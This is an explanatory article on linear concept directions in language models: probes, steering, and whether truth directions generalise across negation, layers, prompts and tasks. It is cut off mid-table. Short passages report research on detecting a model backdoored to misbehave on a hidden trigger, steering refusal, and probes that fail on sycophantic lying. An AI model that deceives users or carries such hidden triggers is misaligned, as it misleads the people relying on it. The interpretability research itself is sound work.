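# Linear concept directions in neural networks: how far they hold, and when a concept needs more than one dimension

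## Concept directions and the senses of "linear"

A concept direction is a direction in a neural network's internal space along which researchers suppose a human concept varies, such as the truth of a sentence or the size of an object. Researchers can use these directions to read what information a model represents before it answers, and to change its answer without retraining it. Both uses depend on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

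The idea of linear concept directions comes from the word vectors of the early 2010s, where the offset from "king" to "queen" was close to the offset from "man" to "woman". Even then, the pattern did not always hold. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. They counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

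A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, this list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so the activation at a given layer is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

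### Finding a direction and using it

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the concept of truth by giving Llama-2 models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and recording the activation at the closing punctuation mark. There are two common ways to get a direction from labelled activations like these.

Logistic regression searches for weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive when the activation h comes from a true statement and negative when it comes from a false one. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. A classifier or regression that uses a weighted sum like this is called a linear probe, and w serves as the direction. Another method finds a direction without a search, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: v = μ(true) −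 μ(false).

Projecting a new activation h onto the direction v gives one number, the readout h·v, and a readout above some threshold counts as "true". Steering uses the same vector to change the model's behavior, replacing h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where v is the mean activation over prompts that a model refuses minus the mean over matched prompts that it answers. Shifting activations along v makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

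For example, suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and that a sentence's truth shifts the activation by (4, 2) while its formality shifts the activation along (0, 1).

| Statement | Activation, formality varies a little | Readout | Activation, formality varies a lot | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, informal | (5, 2) | 24 | (5, −3) | 14 |
| True, neutral | (5, 3) | 26 | (5, 3) | 26 |
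| True, formal | (5, 4) | 28 | (5, 9) | 38 |
| False, informal | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, −5) | −6 |
| False, neutral | (1, 1) | 6 | (1, 1) | 6 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 8 | (1, 7) | 18 |

The true statements average (5, 3) and the false ones (1, 1), so v = (4, 2) and the readout of a point (x, y) is 4x + 2y. The readout averages 26 for true statements and 6 for false ones. A threshold halfway between, at 16, sorts all six statements correctly when formality varies only a little. Steering with α = 1 moves the neutral false statement from (1, 1) to (5, 3), the position of the neutral true statement.

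When formality varies a lot, v is still (4, 2), but formality now affects the readout enough to put two statements on the wrong side of 16. Logistic regression without a weight penalty would converge to the direction (1, 0), which ignores the second number and classifies all six statements correctly. It is the better classifier here, but its direction is a worse estimate of how truth moves the activation. For example, steering by adding (4, 0) to (1, 1) gives (5, 1), a true statement whose formality has dropped by 2.

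Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression and prefer the difference of means. In their experiments it classified about as well, and the directions it found had more influence on the models' answers. For new data of the same kind as the old, they also offer a corrected readout, v·Σ⁻¹h, which tilts the boundary to allow for the interfering property. Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Probe weights measure activations and steering vectors displace them, so the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

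Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, a and b. It is their dot product a·b divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (4, 2) and (1, 0) it is about 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a readout without a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. In the right-hand columns, the true statement scores above the false one in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, while accuracy at the threshold of 16 is four out of six. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfect reversal, which means that the direction still separates the classes but with its sign flipped. Because AUROC depends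 only on order, it does not detect a uniform shift in the readouts. Adding 30 to every readout leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but the old threshold then labels all six statements true.

### Four claims under one name

People who call a concept "linearly represented" may mean that a weighted sum of activations can decode it, or that it occupies a single direction (the one-dimensional view). They may instead mean that activations are sums of contributions from separate concepts, or that the concept's direction keeps its meaning in every context. Decodability is by far the easiest of these to establish, and it can hold when any of the others fails.

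If a concept with value x produces the activation (x, x²), the weights (1, 0) recover x exactly, even though the activations lie on a parabola. Adding (2, 0) to steer from x = 0 to x = 2 gives (2, 0), but the model's own activation for x = 2 is (2, 4). Similarly, if compass headings lie on a circle, one weighted sum with a threshold can pick out headings near east, and another can pick out those near north, but any single projection gives the same value to some pairs of different headings.

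Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can recover a quantity from activations that are not a linear function of it. They fed two known quantities into a small network with random, untrained weights, and with about a hundred hidden units a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the two quantities, and compared two networks with 1,024 units on which the original probe scored the same. In the network trained under a strong penalty on its weights, the quantities explained 99% of the variance in the activations, which formed a flat sheet. In the random network, they explained about 20%, and the sheet bent into a saddle.

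Additivity can also fail when a concept is linearly decodable. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts a and b, each coded as 0 or 1, produce the activation (a, b, ab). The weights (1, 0, 0) decode a without error. But switching a on adds (1, 0, 0) when b is off and (1, 0, 1) when b is on, so the vector that a contributes depends on b.

In its full form, the hypothesis is that a token's representation is a sum of concept vectors. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write this as h = Σ aⱼcⱼ, where the cⱼ are a very large set of nearly perpendicular concept vectors and only a few of the coefficients aⱼ are above zero for any given token. "Paris" might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". Their weaker version adds terms that vary over curved shapes instead of along single directions. Others use the term "weak hypothesis"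 differently. Lee and colleagues and Barez and colleagues use it for the claim that only some concepts have directions. Lee and colleagues fairly object that hardly any result could refute that claim.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, whose group popularised the hypothesis in 2022, conceded that the group's original definition had conflated one-dimensionality with linearity in the mathematical sense. Under his revised definition, features that occur together must add, and a feature present more intensely must have a proportionally longer vector. Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension. A circle in a plane qualifies if it adds to other features and if each point on it moves straight outward as the intensity grows. Olah cares much more about the mathematical property than about the number of dimensions, because most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional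 features, while a failure of addition or scaling would raise basic questions again, such as how to think about a network's weights. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, who found the days of the week arranged in a circle, take the same view in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The circle lies in a flat subspace, so it contradicts the one-dimensional view but not linearity in the mathematical sense.

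A direction can also mean different things in different contexts. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing white discs from black ones, but 99% at identifying discs that belonged to the player about to move. The players alternate, so the direction that marks a white disc on one move marks a black one on the next. A probe fitted only to White's moves would appear to detect colour very accurately. Marks and Tegmark found a similar reversal in Llama-2-13B, where true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions aligned.

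Because of examples like these, Lee and colleagues want anyone who claims that a representation is linear to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset, and to say whether they are claiming that the concept can be decoded or that the model uses it.

### A formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out conditions under which word offsets, probes and steering vectors are aspects of one thing. They consider concepts with two values, defined by pairs of next words that differ in that concept alone, such as king and queen. At its last step a language model gives each candidate word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the activation for the text so far and γ(y) is a vector stored for the word. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and what remains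 is

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences for all such word pairs point along one vector γ_W, then λ·γ_W gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The offset that the word pairs share, γ_W, can therefore be used as a probe for the concept.

For steering, the pairs are texts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Suppose that whenever two texts differ only in gender, their activations differ along the same vector λ_W. Adding λ_W then raises the probability of the female word without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the output is in English or French.

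The vectors γ_W and λ_W can have different coordinates. Relating them requires an inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths, and training does not determine one. Stretching the word vectors and shrinking the activations to compensate leaves every probability unchanged but can change the angles between vectors. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but stretching the first coordinate threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Park and colleagues choose the inner product that puts independently variable concepts at right angles, and prove that γ_W and λ_W are then equal.

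The theorems are narrower than their many citations suggest. They apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. They also require concepts that can be expressed through pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that has no such pairs. A sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

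The right angles that both papers report are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found them almost everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict them. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine near zero is little evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

### What a good score leaves open

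Researchers normally test a probe on held-out examples, which come from the same dataset but were not used to fit the probe. This guards against fitting noise, but not against relying on another property that accompanies the concept throughout the dataset. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in a collection are mostly about men, a probe can learn that association, which will also improve its score on held-out texts from the same collection.

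A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. The usual check is a control task, in which a second probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If the first probe reaches 95% accuracy and the second reaches 90%, the first result is very weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Even if the second probe does poorly, the first may not identify a unique direction, because many probes with different weights can reach the same accuracy, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses.

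Testing whether the model uses what the probe decodes requires a causal intervention, in which one changes part of an activation h and measures the effect on the output. One can delete the component along w, replacing h with h − (h·w/|w|²)w, or swap that component between two inputs. If behaviour changes, the direction matters. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

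In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried the swap on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They fitted regressions for birth year on 8,000 named people, then replaced the component of one person's activation along the fitted direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. An ordinary regression decoded the year best, with an error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for a strongly penalised one. But swapping along the ordinary regression's direction left the predicted decade as far from the target as making no swap (a squared error of 13.7). Swapping along the penalised regression's direction reduced that error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained directly on the effects of the swap.

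This follows from the formula for the weights, which gives each independent axis of variation in the activations a weight of cov/(σ² + λ/n), where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² the variance along the axis, λ the strength of the penalty (not Park's activation) and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, an axis with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while an axis with a variance of 10 and a covariance of 2 gets 0.2, so the probe's direction depends mostly on an axis along which the activations barely vary. With λ/n = 1, the two weights become about 0.001 and 0.18. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the covariance, which for a yes-or-no concept is the direction of the difference of means. This fits what Marks and Tegmark found.

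Emneby and colleagues scored their probes on the same 8,000 people they had fitted them to, so some of the ordinary regression's lead in decoding may come from overfitting. But the same split between decoding and effect appeared in a tiny transformer where the data contained every possible input sequence up to the length tested, so sampling error can't explain it there.

The mismatch also appears within a direction that does affect behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped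 up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects changed the answer, but probes could read little about the count from those tokens. In the last layer, probes could read the count from them, although swapping them no longer changed the answer.

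Decoding is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, which does not require the model to use the direction. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. The detector's direction was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Its builders thought it worked because triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the score is poor evidence that this direction represents danger.

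## Truth directions on new statements, tasks and prompts

Researchers have tested truth directions on new data more than directions for any other concept, because a truth direction that worked everywhere could reveal when a model produces a statement that it represents as false. The direction would have to work out of distribution, on data that differ in kind from the data used to fit it. For example, a probe fitted to sentences about cities may have to classify negations, sums, or answers that the model wrote.

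In 2023, Marks and Tegmark claimed that language models above a certain size represent the truth of factual statements linearly. Their probes transferred between different topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, probes fitted to comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. They also changed the 13B model's answers using the difference between its mean activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. Adding this direction to the activations for false vocabulary statements moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its verdict on true ones, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements moved the verdict 97% of the way to its verdict on false ones.

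Wording doesn't explain the transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of the city statements and their negations, then tested it on negated vocabulary statements. It scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. Plausibility is a stronger alternative explanation, because true sentences tend to be probable, but it fails on negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, and across the negated vocabulary statements truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, so the truth probes must have found something else. The steering results separate truth from plausibility less clearly. In the 13B model, the direction for likely text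 moved the verdicts by 70% and 54%, although it classified truth poorly.

### The failure on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a truth probe can fail on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that takes one activation as input, and trained it on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements on several topics. It correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts, a topic it was not trained on, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to 37–41% when they negated those statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

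A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. Scores well below that mean the probe had learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in ordinary sentences and negatively in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably never found a representation of truth. These probes were not linear, so the failure can't be due to using a single direction.

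Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that leaves room for a truth direction. In their model, the activation for a statement is approximately

a = μ + τt_G + τp·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated.

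The product τp is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" deleted. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp = +1, because Paris is in France. In effect, t_P tracks whether the city matches the country, while t_G tracks whether the whole sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature that might behave like t_P.

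Suppose μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The true affirmative statement has activation (1, 2) and the false one (−1, −2), so the difference of means is v = (2, 4) and the readout of a point (x, y) is 2x + 4y. The readout is 10 for the true affirmative statement and −10 for the false one. The true negated statement is at (1, −2), with a readout of −6, and the false one is at (−1, 2), with a readout of 6. The probe therefore classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. The table shows the same calculation for shorter versions of t_P, with the probe refitted to the affirmative statements each time.

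| Statement | τ | τp | Readout, t_P = (0, 2) | Readout, t_P = (0, 1) | Readout, t_P = (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 | −6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 6 | 0 | −1.5 |

In general, the readout of a true negated statement minus that of a false one is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), whatever the angle between t_G and t_P. On negated statements, the probe reverses if t_P is longer, fails to separate true from false if the lengths are equal, and works if t_G is longer. Fitting the probe to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes it work in all three cases. t_P then cancels out, so the true statements average (1, 0), the false ones average (−1, 0), and v = (2, 0) sorts all four correctly.

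Bürger and colleagues estimated the two vectors at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using affirmative and negated statements on five topics and testing on a sixth. Classifying by t_G was highly accurate on both kinds of statement, while classifying by t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but close to 0% accurate on negated ones. A classifier built around t_G also detected lies in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer. It correctly classified about 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. Its advantage was smaller on statements joined by "and" or "or", at 75% compared with 70%.

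The activations of true and false statements differ within a plane, but t_G separates them by itself, and t_P corresponds to a different yes-or-no concept. These results are sometimes cited as showing that truth is two-dimensional, which is misleading because each concept has one direction, as the one-dimensional view predicts. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so some features outside the plane correlate with truth only within a topic.

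### The same test at every layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) asked how much these findings depend on the layer. They took three sets of true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark (F0 to F2 in the table below) and built six more, graded by how many steps it takes to check a statement. They fitted a logistic regression probe to each set at every layer of four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family, and tested each probe on the other sets. Most of the figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

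| Task | What the statement asserts |
|---|---|
| F0 | A city is in a country |
| F1 | A city is not in a country |
| F2 | Two such facts, joined by "and" |
| F3 | Exactly so many of 2 listed cities are in a country |
| F4 | Exactly so many of 5 listed cities are in a country |
| F5 | Counts for two countries at once, over 6 cities |
| A1, A2, A3 | The result of a sum with one, two or three operations |

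A probe fitted to F0 was nearly perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked well on F1 too.

The lengths of t_P and t_G account for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by layer 16 t_G dominated and t_P's share had fallen. If these shares roughly follow the squared lengths of the vectors, the model passes through the three cases of the worked example in order. The early probes can't be detecting polarity alone, so Poulis and colleagues' description of them as mainly capturing sentence polarity isn't quite right. Every statement in F1 is negated, so a probe that detected only the "not"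 would score 0.5 there. To score 0, a probe has to track whether the city matches the country. A natural reading is that the early layers have looked up whether the two match and the later ones have applied the "not" to the result.

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane found there is a temporary stage of the computation rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. This seems right. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and for their negations were opposed in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned. A probe's score on familiar data is therefore a bad guide to which layer to use, since layer 7 looks as good as layer 25 on F0.

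Layer choice also complicates the best evidence that negation is a problem only for weak models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated statements in several Llama models. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The trend is clear, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is lenient. But they tested each model at only one layer, again layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some of that model's failures might disappear a few layers later.

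The trend with size also has exceptions. In the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark found that a difference-of-means probe performed poorly overall when fitted to city statements and their negations, but well when fitted to both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. They could not explain the difference.

### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments, the model reads only a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asks whether the following statement is correct, gives the statement and ends with "Answer:". For the simple factual tasks F0 to F2, the directions fitted under the two prompts were almost perpendicular. Probes fitted without the question lost much of their accuracy when it was added, in some layers for F0 and F1 and across layers for F3 to F5. Directions fitted under differently worded questions were close to one another.

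Asking the question can help a probe generalise if the probe is also fitted with the question in the prompt. At layer 25, a probe fitted to two-operation sums transferred weakly to the simple factual tasks without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. For one-operation sums, the average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the question helped mainly when probes fitted to the counting tasks were tested on the simple factual ones.

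Control prompts show that the question isn't enough on its own to turn the direction. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction went back to nearly where it had been with no question. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. A line of nonsense as long as the question, followed by the statement and "Answer:", also turned the direction, though by less and without improving transfer. One possible explanation is that the "Answer:" cue puts the probe at the point where the model is preparing its reply, so that the probe partly picks up the coming "yes" or "no". Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' replies, so their data can't show whether this is right.

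### Counting and multi-step arithmetic

The clearest limit the study found is on statements that need intermediate results. A probe fitted to F3, which counts over two cities, reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on new F3 statements. It reached only 0.57, barely above chance, on F4, which counts over five cities. A probe fitted to F4 reached 0.82.

A linear probe fitted on F4 statements reaches 0.82, so the activations contain much of the information needed to separate true F4 statements from false ones. The F3 probe reads the same activations but scores only 0.57, missing nearly all of that information, so its low score does not just reflect the model's failure to work out the answer. The shortfall from 1.0 to 0.82 is what no linear probe of this kind could recover, and the further drop to 0.57 comes from using the wrong direction. In practice only the 0.57 would apply, because fitting the better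 probe requires labelled examples of the new task, which a general truth direction is meant to make unnecessary. The user also could not tell from the readouts alone that the direction had stopped working.

Poulis and colleagues suggest that F3 behaves like the simple tasks because the model can avoid counting and just check that both cities are in France, which is no harder than checking two facts joined by "and". They also tested lists of three and four cities. The score of a probe fitted and tested on the same task dropped once the list reached three cities, but hardly fell further at four and five.

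Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Truth directions for sums appeared in later layers than those for simple facts. Probes fitted to one-operation sums did much worse on two operations and even worse on three. Probes fitted to two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three. There may be only a weak truth direction for three-operation sums, since even a probe fitted to them reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked for a judgement.

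Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of sentence length, because the harder statements are also longer. The test with different list lengths is some evidence against it, since going from three cities to five adds more words than going from two to three but lowers accuracy much less. But that test used probes on their own task, so it doesn't explain why the F3 probe failed on F4. Bürger and colleagues had found that readouts along t_G shrink as sentences get longer. Uniform shrinkage would make a fixed threshold unreliable but wouldn't change the AUROC. The F4 probe may also rely on some feature peculiar to F4 that happens to correlate with truth, in which case 0.82 overstates how well the model represents truth on that task.

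All four models are small (2 to 9 billion parameters), and none is a reasoning model. The simple directions might well extend further into counting and arithmetic in larger models, but nobody has shown this.

### Correct answers and true statements

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied a different quantity, whether a model's own answer is correct, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They fitted probes to predict correctness on seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better (r = 0.59).

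They describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, which is generous because random directions in a space this large have cosines very close to zero. But the result has support from other models. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers from a science exam, a biology exam and a test of common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were within 0.17 of zero.

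Detecting whether a model's own answer is correct differs from detecting whether a statement it reads is true. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may represent that answer as true, so a probe for correctness has to rely on other signs, such as how hard the question seemed. Those signs could easily differ between a biology question and a word problem. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded question answering from their definition of truth. These results are therefore strong evidence against using one probe to catch a model's mistakes in every subject, but much weaker evidence against a shared direction for the truth of statements that the model reads. Correctness and truth are not wholly separate, however, since Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted to simple statements carried over to question answering, though Poulis and colleagues describe that transfer as weaker than the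 transfer to logical variants.

Misalignment can make a probe much less useful in practice. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers a probe accepted below 30% on an unseen subject. An ordinary probe accepted, on average, 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. The most cautious method of setting the threshold reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but also reduced the share of right answers accepted to 24%.

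### Is there a general direction as well?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both camps are right because a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. They propose that a probe fitted to one dataset picks up a mixture of these directions. They tested five types of truth, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe fitted to any one type worked well on the others, which is probably the strongest evidence so far for a truth direction that spans very different subject matter.

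The same probes were close to useless on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The other kind came from statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label the true statements in this set as lies because they go against the user's instruction. That use of "lie" is debatable, and a probe for factual truth should get these labels backwards, so the failure on sycophancy is more informative. That failure was milder in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant. Probes fitted to the other types of truth, except ethical truth, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

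When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist and that fitting to one domain fails to find them, but one probe could work in every domain even if the domains shared no truth direction. For example, if truth shifts activations by (1, 0) in one domain and by (0, 1) in another, the direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both. With thousands of dimensions, a probe could add up many unrelated directions in this way.

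Azizian and colleagues found that a probe fitted to all seven of their datasets performed only slightly worse than the specialised probes, and that the sum of the seven separate probes did about as well. But when they fitted a probe to six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. A probe can do well on domains it was trained on even if they share no direction, so transfer to a domain that was left out is better evidence of a shared one. The five types of truth pass that test, while most of the question-answering tasks fail it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new ones, so the variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal.

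Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost exactly which probes transfer where. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test domain, explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)].

This improves on ordinary cosines, which give full weight to thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary. Two probes can therefore agree substantially despite a low ordinary cosine, such as those Azizian and colleagues report. But the 98% is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' readouts on the test data. Since w_B was fitted to the test domain and is nearly perfect there, a probe whose readouts correlate with those of w_B will score well. Computing w_B also requires labels from the test domain,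 so the measure can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one in an unlabelled domain.

Steering gives some reason to doubt that models use the general direction. Ying and colleagues measured the ratio between the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the correct answer to a factual question and the probability it assigned to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 shifts the odds by about 5%. The comparison was also uneven, because the questions were factual and the general direction had been fitted partly to sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy direction lowered the ratio even more. The result is consistent with the general direction being a sum of specialised ones,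 but is far from establishing it.

A model could plausibly learn a shared truth direction because doing so helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false linearly, because the reliability of the earlier text helped predict what came next. It remains open whether this process yields one direction across many kinds of fact.

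### When refitting the probe does not help

Most of these failures involve a direction fitted on one set of inputs and used on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for a deeper problem. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, Yoda's inverted word order, negation, or translation into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements in ten models. If one of these probes fails, the cause can't be a direction carried over from ordinary text.

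Negation did not lower scores under these conditions, at least for the non-linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model examined closely. This supports the view that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe rather than from what the model represents. The other changes did lower scores. For typos and changes to punctuation and word order, the drop grew with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model. Translation lowered scores even more, though it left perplexity about the same. Scores fell no less for statements that the model could answer correctly in their original form than for the rest.

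Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from typos and punctuation changes, because a city's name can be so garbled that nobody could judge the sentence. Translation is better evidence, since it mostly preserves the meaning. Their results also suggest that making models larger won't solve the problem. On simple true-or-false statements, Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy fastest as the text became less familiar, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B hardly lost any. In the 8B model, a linear probe on the activations held up better than asking the model whether a statement was true and comparing the probabilities of the two answers, which lost accuracy about one and a half times as fast.

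## Separating the shared part of a direction from the part tied to one dataset

A direction fitted to one dataset is usually the sum of two parts. The shared part separates positive from negative examples in every dataset, while the specific part does so only in the dataset used for fitting. Both parts improve the probe's score on the training data, so fitting doesn't favour the shared part.

Suppose a concept moves an activation to +s when it is present and to −s when it is absent, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each number. Only the first number responds to the concept in the same way everywhere, so the shared direction is (1, 0, 0). A probe fitted in setting A finds (1, 2, 0), which is the shared part plus a specific part of (0, 2, 0). With a threshold of 0, the two directions have these accuracies:

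| Setting | s | Shared direction (1, 0, 0) | Direction fitted in A (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
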